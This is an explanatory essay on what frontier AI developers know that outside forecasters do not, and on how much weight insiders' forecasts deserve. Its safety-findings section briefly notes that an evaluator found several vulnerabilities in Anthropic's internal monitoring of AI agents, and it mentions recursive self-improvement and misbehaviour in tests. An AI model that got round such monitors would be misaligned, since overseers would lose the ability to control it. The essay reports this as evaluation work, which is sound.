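# The information gap between frontier AI developers and outside forecasters

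## What frontier developers know that outsiders do not

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They know much about the state of AI that outsiders learn months later or never learn. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

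Governments, investors and safety researchers all plan around forecasts of AI progress, but forecasters differ in what information they can see. Insiders have access to a frontier developer's non-public information, usually because they are employees or executives. Outside forecasters rely on public results, estimates and rumour, so they may try to predict when AI will do something that a developer's unreleased system can already do. Some outside forecasters are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Others are academics, bloggers or investors.

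### From pretraining to release

Developers begin training a model such as Claude, or the ones behind ChatGPT, with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most of what developers do afterwards as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text after this first stage, so lower is better. To compute the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct text a probability of one half would have a loss of about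 0.69, while a probability of three quarters would give a loss of about 0.29.

Anthropic's chief science officer explains that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Labs rarely share their loss figures. During pretraining, the people who know about the model are mostly those training it and the executives who approved the cost. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts even early word of a new pretraining run as sensitive business information.

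The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss does not measure these abilities, so an employee who has seen only the loss curve knows less about the finished model than one who has watched it work.

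Developers spend months testing and refining a model before releasing it, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and was still months from release. A few outsiders are involved before release, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies to check models for national security risks.

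A developer's staff often start using a model for their work before testing is over. This is internal deployment, the use of a model within the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues define it by the work the model does (AI research, training data, evaluations and so on), so a model that customers can also buy still counts. The wider definition suits forecasting better, since a released model that writes a company's training code speeds up its successor just as an unreleased one would. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that labs develop models in secret and announce them only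 on release. Tests timed for release come too late to catch problems that arise during internal use.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports its tests of the model's capabilities and safety, and anyone with an account can start checking those results. The internal lead is the time by which a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best released one. Some models may never be released. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep a growing number of their best systems in-house, because a tool that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot buy it. Developers do not always keep unreleased models secret, though. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large improvement in hacking ability, before releasing it.

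### Five kinds of private knowledge

Most obviously, insiders know the capabilities of unreleased models. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Forecasters track its doubling time. Suppose the best public model has a horizon of 20 hours and the doubling time is four months. Asked when a public model will first reach 40 hours, an outsider will answer four months. An insider who has seen an internal model reach 40 hours, and knows that the company plans to release it next month, will answer one month. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives a real example, in which the public data on Anthropic's models are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and only the internal models rule this out.

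It is even harder for outsiders to observe how much of a company's work its models do and how much faster the work goes as a result. Both matter for forecasting when an AI system will design and build its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for that end point, which the company wrote it had not reached. Others use the term for the whole process by which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

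Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up that its research got from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version sounded less sure. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Outside forecasts depend on such numbers. Anthropic had reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says in its full title that the writer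 would "radically shorten" their timelines if that were true.

A developer also knows how much computing power it has and how it plans to use it, including which chips will arrive when, how large the next training run will be, and how capacity will be divided between research and customers. The person scheduling the largest training run of 2027 hardly needs to forecast how much compute it will use. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders could predict the capabilities of internal models better if they knew what share of internal inference (computing spent on running models rather than training them) goes to those models, because extra inference compute can make a model far more capable than its training compute would suggest. Anthropic surprised many people in December 2026 by disclosing that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In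 *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

Training methods also bear on how much progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Outsiders had long argued over whether pretraining had stopped producing gains. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released its loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wrote that a closed lab had "finally" supplied some evidence. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical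 probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text now grows by about 17 percent a year, up from about 2 percent.

OpenAI measured the curve on text from its own codebase, so it may be a better guide to code than to language in general. Still, its staff could see the bend forming over most of 2026, while outsiders saw it in late November. Staff may also know whether better methods or bigger runs caused the bend, which matters because only better methods would keep working without more chips.

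The remaining kind of knowledge is safety findings: dangerous abilities, misbehaviour in tests and holes in safeguards. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. After their discovery, they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. A forecaster predicting the date in the summer of 2026 from the old plans would have been wrong by years. Some findings can only be made by someone with inside access. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

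### The International AI Safety Report's account

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, comes closest to an official description of the gap. It lists "information asymmetries" as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, market failures and problems of institutional design. Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that even if the science were settled, policymakers would lack information that developers have, such as what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development and how models performed on internal evaluations. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons, including intellectual property and security, to keep quiet about training data, but add that silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted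 or unlicensed material.

The cost of training widens the gap because independent scientists cannot afford to repeat developers' work and check it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Bengio and colleagues also note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones.

They gave that last fact one sentence, although it is probably the most important on the list for forecasting. They were writing for policymakers, who need to know whether a system is dangerous. The contents of the training data matter a great deal for that, but rather less for predicting how capable next year's models will be. They were cautious about whether matters were improving, because several jurisdictions had introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules too recently for anyone to know how useful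 they would be. In the first edition, a year earlier, they had written that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". More has become public since, much of it because companies chose to publish it. Anthropic, for example, now reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

### Degrees of inside

An OpenAI researcher has inside knowledge of OpenAI but is an outside forecaster on most questions about Anthropic, despite having a good technical education. Pachocki hesitated before publishing OpenAI's loss figures because they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. That worry makes sense only if competitors did not already have this information.

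Frontier developers also restrict information internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic findings. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are, which suggests that not everyone can. An engineer on a consumer app may therefore know little more about the next model than a well-read outsider does. Even a chief scientist has to base much of an industry-wide forecast on public evidence about other companies.

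Several groups know more than the public but less than employees. Former staff, investors, journalists and researchers with friends at the companies hear things that they often cannot check or repeat. Evaluators may see far more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, and let METR interview staff. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer, would have still more access, close to an employee's. Anthropic plans to take them from several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding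 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The US government heard about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, but it heard from the companies themselves. Regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes this to a circular legal requirement, under which regulators may demand the relevant facts only once they have jurisdiction but need those facts to show that they have it.

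### What outside forecasters work from

Outside forecasters have to draw inferences from tests of released models, benchmark scores, chip sales, data-centre construction, company filings, leaks and rumour. These inferences can be ingenious but are easy to get wrong. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses revenue as evidence. Combined sales at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he could see. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, which could happen without either company's growth rate rising. Todd recognised this and thought the open question was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the revenue.

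Insiders do not have to guess at most of this for their own company, and many of them have been predicting very fast progress. Outsiders have to decide how far to believe them. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, many readers began to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz was puzzled that they had waited, when people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops". A reader who had waited could reply that those people, unlike METR, work for companies with something to sell. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer puts the chance that AI will run most AI research by the end of 2027 at 60 percent, and a superforecaster puts it at 20 percent. A minister who has both estimates but cannot see the engineer's evidence still has to choose a figure to plan on.

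## The case for giving insiders more weight

Some people think insiders' forecasts deserve more weight. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote, "You can see the future first in San Francisco," in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published after he left OpenAI. He thought perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in that city and the AI labs, understood what was coming. Others had called them crazy, but by his account they had correctly predicted the advances of recent years, and "they are the ones building this technology".

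Lab leaders have since made the same claim about themselves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that, from the labs' perspective, "the world is not prepared". On September 2 he asked Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming soon. Six days later OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Some journalists have also come to favor deferring to insiders. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), written after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, calls it "reckless not to take them seriously", since they see models that the public has not.

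These insiders had particular outsiders in mind. Aschenbrenner was criticizing Nvidia analysts and mainstream pundits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Issues Warning on AI's Acceleration From Inside the Fast Lane*, when OpenAI wrote that AI is advancing faster than most people realize, it meant people who still think of AI as chatbots and search tools. A superforecaster who follows the field closely may not make the same mistake.

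Aschenbrenner's own forecast also needed little inside knowledge. He noted that everything in the essay came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about the same. Together they make a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He expected somewhat more, about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027, and reasoned that this would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents. He wrote that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" once you look at the trends.

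Insiders deserve extra weight only if they know something that the public trends leave out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relied on a public trend in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January. He wrote that if exponential progress continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He called that "not certain", but pointed to a decade-long record that outsiders can inspect too.

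### Sight of the next model

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029. GPT-3.5 had just got a D, and Caplan had never lost a public bet. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which got an A. Aschenbrenner tells this story to show that sceptics keep losing, but the dates also support giving insiders more weight. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for Redwood Research, that OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The model had therefore existed for about five months when Caplan made his bet, and an afternoon using it would have helped him more than any skill at forecasting.

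This argument is very strong for questions that will resolve within a release cycle or so, and it weakens quickly after that. Shlegeris guessed that joining an AI company would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median. He is unusually well connected, so most outsiders are probably further behind. He was also judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe rather than for forecasting, so the 2.5-month figure is only an illustration here.

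Suppose nobody knows whether AI capability doubles every four months or every six. Forecasts for three months from now would differ by only a quarter of a doubling between the two rates. An insider's head start of 2.5 months is worth more than that, about 0.6 of a doubling at the faster rate, so the insider has a real advantage. At seven and a half months, the uncertainty about the rate matters as much as the head start. After five years, one rate gives 15 doublings and the other gives 10, a 32-fold difference in capability, while the head start is still worth a factor of only about 1.5.

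A new model can help with the longer forecast if it shows which rate of progress is right. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that, "based on internal results", he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders should count this as evidence, but it is weaker than having seen a finished model pass an exam, because internal results can show that progress is fast today without showing that it will stay fast for five years. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

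Shlegeris expected the insiders' head start to shrink for a while, as competition forced companies to release models sooner, and then to grow if one company pulled far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself. He wrote this before Anthropic released Mythos. By November 2026, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop*, citing sources, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

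### Knowing which methods worked

In mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. The public saw little until OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that a quiet year since GPT-4 had led some people to declare that progress was hitting a wall.

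Knowledge of a training method stays useful for longer than a look at one model, because a method that works can improve several generations of models. Someone who knew about RLSlow in 2023 had a reason, independent of pretraining, to expect fast progress in 2025.

Insiders also know which approaches failed, and companies seldom publish their failures. Shlegeris believes that OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. At least one public scenario of rapid AI progress had relied partly on such gains. In an earlier case he cites, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text.

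Insiders also know their companies' priorities. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but that the company considers automating AI research and alignment research more urgent. An outsider extrapolating from mathematics results would mistake the trend for a limit of the technology, when it is partly a choice that OpenAI could reverse next quarter.

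It is unclear how much of this remains secret. Shlegeris suspects that there are fewer important secrets than there used to be. He points out that models with downloadable weights are not far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data. He admits that their developers probably trained them partly on the closed models' outputs, so the gap in methods may be wider than it looks. Staff can also misjudge what is secret. Shlegeris had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about training models to reason.

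### Practical judgement

Pachocki describes the study of these models as largely an experimental science, and experimenters learn much that they never write down. An engineer who has run hundreds of training jobs has a sense of how often a gain in a small experiment survives in a large one, and of which high scores will carry over to real work. An outsider could not acquire the same judgment by reading all the company's memos. By OpenAI's account, this judgment is also much of what its people still contribute. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying in September that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue". More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

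People acquire judgement through feedback. A researcher finds out within days or weeks whether an experiment worked, but nobody has had feedback on more than a handful of five-year forecasts about AI. Being close to a project can even make people worse at predicting when it will be finished. People tend to badly underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* offers this as one possible reason why researchers sound more optimistic when asked directly for a date than when asked how far their field has come.

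Marking down every insider forecast by the same amount for optimism would be a mistake, though, because recent progress has often been faster than insiders expected. Altman said in February 2026 that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought, and by September people inside the companies were telling Axios that the technology kept improving faster than they had thought possible. An engineer's feel for experiments is probably most useful for narrow technical questions, such as whether more training will fix a weakness in the current model.

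### Warnings against interest

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

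An employee might praise the company's products whether or not they believed in them, so praise is weak evidence of what they think. But few people would give up equity to issue a warning they thought was false. If believers are ten times as likely as doubters to resign in protest, a resignation multiplies by ten the odds that the speaker is sincere. Axios makes the same point about the whole industry, noting that its calls for restraint come from the people with "the clearest view" of progress and the strongest incentives to keep racing. Amodei called for slower progress that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

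Critics reply that warnings are good for business. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had dismissed Anthropic's safety alerts as a "sales pitch". But Berrien reports in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night*, for the conservative Daily Wire, that after Coxon's post Sacks also demanded a halt to Anthropic's stock-market listing until someone had investigated the claims. His demand shows that warnings can also put a company's business at risk. The listing still went ahead, so the warnings may have done the company little harm.

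It helps to judge staff separately from their employers. The New York legislator Alex Bores accuses tech companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. This is a good reason to doubt a corporate blog post, but little reason to doubt Coxon. His sacrifice was limited, though, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still held equity in OpenAI. Aschenbrenner was not speaking against his interest at all. He went on to start a hedge fund, profiled in Fortune (2025), and a financier who bets on AI does well when others come to share his forecast.

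A warning that harms the speaker's own interests shows that the speaker believes it, but the belief may still be false. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that many people at frontier AI companies hold a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. He remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway AI self-improvement was months away.

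Checking whether people worry more as they learn more would be one way to tell whether insiders' views rest on evidence or faith. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Inside information could explain this pattern, because senior staff see more of it. The pattern could also arise if the most worried people joined first and got promoted, which is plausible given Anthropic's reputation for caution. Surveying the same employees before and after they gained access to a new model would help to separate the two explanations.

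Coxon did not claim to expose a hidden fact, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The Axios writers who urged readers to take the warnings seriously also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". An outsider can reasonably conclude from the warnings that progress feels very fast inside the companies and that staff do not trust the current safety plans. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate also depends on much else, including what governments do over the next ten years, and he has no special insight into that.

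### Which questions the case covers

When forecasting the whole field, outsiders should give more weight to an insider who says "we have this" than to one who says "this is still far off". Suppose the question is when any company will first release a model that can do some task. An employee who has watched an internal model do it, and knows the release date, knows the latest possible answer, since a rival can only make it earlier. An employee whose company's model failed has learned much less, because another company's model may have succeeded. Staff at American companies, for example, knew no more than anyone else about DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that Shlegeris says was much better than most of them expected.

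The case for giving insiders more weight mostly doesn't extend to adoption and economic effects. A developer sees its own sales before anyone else does, which helps somewhat in predicting next quarter's demand. But how quickly hospitals, banks and ministries reorganize their work depends on law, habit and budgets, and an AI researcher has no privileged information about those. *Notes on Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness paper* (2025) criticizes him for underrating the gap between development in the lab and widespread deployment, "mistaking a clear view for a short distance". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated forecasts, rates them as more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The same caution applies to Amodei's warning of massive job losses, because he is well placed to predict what Claude will be able to do next year but much less so to predict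 how employers will respond.

Insiders also disagree with one another. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that in early 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away, while Amodei expected his "country of geniuses" in two to three. Some insider forecasts are too vague to defer to. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check. Outsiders can also count the same opinion twice. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that lab employees discuss their views openly on Twitter and that theirs is "not a secret insider opinion". A forecaster who has already accounted for those views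 should not change their forecast again after hearing them from an employee in person, unless the employee has seen something new.

Within these limits, the case is strong. Outsiders forecasting what AI models will be able to do over the next several months should move their estimates towards those of insiders, and should move them a long way when someone who has used an unreleased model makes a specific, dated claim about it. This holds even for an outsider who distrusts the companies and forecasts better than their staff do, because skill cannot make up for not having seen the result. The same reasoning applies only partly to the minister's question of whether AI will run most AI research by the end of 2027. The engineer knows how much of the work AI already does at one company and which methods are still improving, so the superforecaster should go above 20 percent. But the deadline is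 more than a year away, and the engineer has no inside knowledge of most of that period either.

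## The case for giving outsiders as much weight or more

Some people would leave the superforecaster's estimate at 20 percent and tell the engineer to give a lower one. They may think that insiders know little of importance that outsiders don't, or that insiders are biased, however much they know. A minister should act differently depending on which argument is right. If insiders know little extra, the minister would gain nothing by questioning the engineer in private, but if they know a lot and slant what they say in public, a private conversation could be very valuable.

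The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make both arguments in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, under the heading "Let's stop deferring to insiders". Industry leaders had assured everyone that making models bigger would keep working for a few more years. Then news organizations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Within weeks the industry was promoting "inference scaling" instead, which means letting a model do more computation on each question. The essay treats this reversal as a sign that insiders "don't have any kind of crystal ball". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called it the most insightful essay on AI he had seen in a long time.

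However, the about-face is better evidence that insiders were biased than that they were ignorant. Narayanan and colleagues accept that many labs had trained larger models without releasing them. Staff at those labs must have known the results before any reporter did, and outsiders would have learned something from seeing them.

### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

Buck Shlegeris thinks insiders have an information advantage, but he estimates it at only 2.5 months. By this he means that he would value the private information from a job at a frontier developer as much as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later, including gossip as well as publications. The comparison leaves out the job's other benefits, such as using the newest models for his research.

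To reach a number, Shlegeris goes through what employees learn about safety work, model capabilities and algorithms. He thinks safety work matters most. Employees know far more than outsiders do about how their company trains models to behave, what goes wrong and how it prevents misuse. For example, very little is public about how companies carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, though one reader commenting on Shlegeris's post thought it was already fairly open. Employees disagree about how much this knowledge matters. Some whom Shlegeris knows changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI moderately after learning it, while others say it made little difference.

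He ranks capabilities second. By his count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, but he thinks companies now release most models soon after they finish training and testing them. When he was writing, Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos, but it still published test results a month after its staff began using the model. People with early access also can't foresee everything. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even those who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 surprised staff at American labs.

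Algorithms come last. He thinks no publicly known change in model architecture since GPT-1 is important for understanding alignment. He makes exceptions for the Chinchilla scaling laws, the training of reasoning models, and the discovery that reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not bring massive gains. Outsiders can now see all three fairly well.

This ranking suits someone trying to make AI go well, but a forecaster would probably reverse it. The details of character training are almost no help in predicting what models will be able to do in 2028, while every one of his exceptions under algorithms would have changed a forecast. He says the Chinchilla laws would have been useful for predicting progress. For forecasting, 2.5 months may therefore be too low, even for someone with his contacts. He would like someone to run a proper survey.

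Executives also know more than their staff. Shlegeris thinks the information gap between an outside researcher like him and a technical employee is more than half the gap between him and the company's chief executive. If months are a fair measure of the gap, the chief executive's advantage would be equivalent to seeing less than five months into the future.

Narayanan and colleagues reached a similar figure from a different argument. They estimate that insiders are "at most a few months" ahead, because many companies are close to the frontier and some publish a lot, and they consider this lead minor for a three-year forecast. They add that academia has as much AI expertise as industry, and that the crude extrapolation behind most AI forecasts needs little expertise. Aschenbrenner's counting of factors of ten is a good example of such extrapolation. They also think technical people tend to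 overrate the technical side of a question and underrate the business and social side, which makes them overconfident.

The essay also draws evidence from whistleblowers. Insiders had long hinted that the public would worry more if it knew what they knew. When some of them came forward, according to the essay, they revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, but they had mostly been speculating about the dangers like everyone else. Coxon's resignation in 2026 fits this description, since he did not claim to expose a hidden fact.

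Some replies to Shlegeris's post suggest that insiders are further ahead on methods than on models. One reader wrote that people inside a lab work on ideas for years before the lab knows whether they will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the reader still found them much more informative than anything posted on Twitter. Another reader said that people learn more by running their own experiments than by reading everyone else's results. If these readers are right, a forecaster looking two or three years ahead has more to learn from insiders than Narayanan and colleagues suggest.

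### Whether autumn 2026 fits the prediction

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink under competition and then grow once one company was solidly ahead. He thought this might happen near an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI does so much of the research that progress speeds up dramatically. He also expected gossip to dry up.

By autumn 2026 the advantage seems to have grown, given the unreleased models that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had. The rest of the prediction fits less well, because no single company had pulled clear of its rivals. In a 2026 statement reproduced on the website of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, backers including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence said that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" but are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Companies can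 evidently keep strong models to themselves while the race is still close, perhaps because more dangerous models take longer to test.

Companies have also continued to release information. OpenAI published its loss figures, and Anthropic now reports how much of its research AI does. Shlegeris had thought that regulation and employees' demands might push companies towards openness. Outsiders in late 2026 probably know more facts about internal models than they did a year earlier, though they are further behind the models themselves.

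He also warned that the amount of progress in a month can change. If capability doubles every eight months, a model from 2.5 months in the future is about 24 percent more capable than today's. If it doubles every four months, the difference is about 54 percent. So even if the delay had stayed the same, the insiders' advantage would have grown as progress sped up.

### A disagreement of twenty years

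All these estimates of the head start are in months, but insiders and outsiders often disagree by decades. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

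Amodei used a looser definition, which explains some of the difference. A head start of 2.5 months, or even a year, does not directly explain the rest. Seeing an internal model could still justify a large change in a forecast if it showed that progress had permanently sped up, but insiders were predicting AGI within a few years long before 2026. Most of the disagreement must come from how people interpret evidence that both sides can see. Bias could affect that interpretation on either side, and the panel can't claim to be neutral. In 2025 its median expert gave only a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

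### Money, recruits and policy

The most obvious source of bias is money. A frontier developer needs investors to pay for computing power years before it earns the money back, and they will do so only if they expect much stronger models. Employees who hold equity gain from the same expectation. Narayanan and colleagues call this the "huge and obvious reason" to give insiders' views less weight, and think the companies have a record of saying what suits them commercially. Even an honest employee who has turned down other jobs to hold shares in an AI company will find it unpleasant to conclude that progress is about to stall, and may look harder for flaws in the arguments that it will. Promising anonymity doesn't correct this bias, because it only makes it safer for employees to admit doubts they already have.

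Bold forecasts also help with hiring. In *Narrative power in the AI era*, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital describes talk of superintelligence as partly a recruiting strategy, because leading researchers find it much more inspiring than improving ad targeting. It quotes Altman's June 2025 statement that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Researchers who could work anywhere may well prefer a company that claims to be close to building superintelligence.

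People who want governments to act soon also have a reason to say the danger is near. Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The statement on automating AI research likewise follows its forecast directly with a request that society have "the option to buy time". But people may want early action because they sincerely think the danger is near, so a policy aim alone is weak evidence that a forecast is inflated.

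### Who joins and who speaks

A company's staff could be mostly optimists about AI even if it gave them no financial reason to be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to go and work for a company investing heavily in them. AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people's views on AI depend partly on what they know about it and partly on unrelated things, such as temperament and their reading of history. By this reasoning, people whose temperament makes them expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, so its members will expect AI sooner than a random group of people would after learning the same facts.

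Katja Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, looked for this effect in public predictions made since 2000. She compared researchers working directly on human-level AI with other AI researchers. The two groups' median dates were 18 years apart, and about 85 percent of the researchers working on human-level AI were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. But the groups contained only 13 and 16 statements. Grace also recognized that other explanations would produce much the same graph. People working on human-level AI might have underestimated how long their own project would take, or been close enough to the work to see something others had missed.

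People then select themselves a second time when they decide whether to speak. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the hypothetical example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and those who expect it later will have no reason to. A reader who collected the predictions would conclude that everyone expected human-level AI by 2050. Something similar may happen inside a company, where an engineer who expects an ordinary few years has no reason to post about it.

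These filters affect judgements far more than reports. An optimist and a pessimist who watch the same model finish a week's work should describe it similarly, even if they disagree about what comes next. Joining early because of a belief is also not a bias if the belief was correct. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the leaders of AI companies "obviously selected to be bullish", but says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic.

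### Shared assumptions

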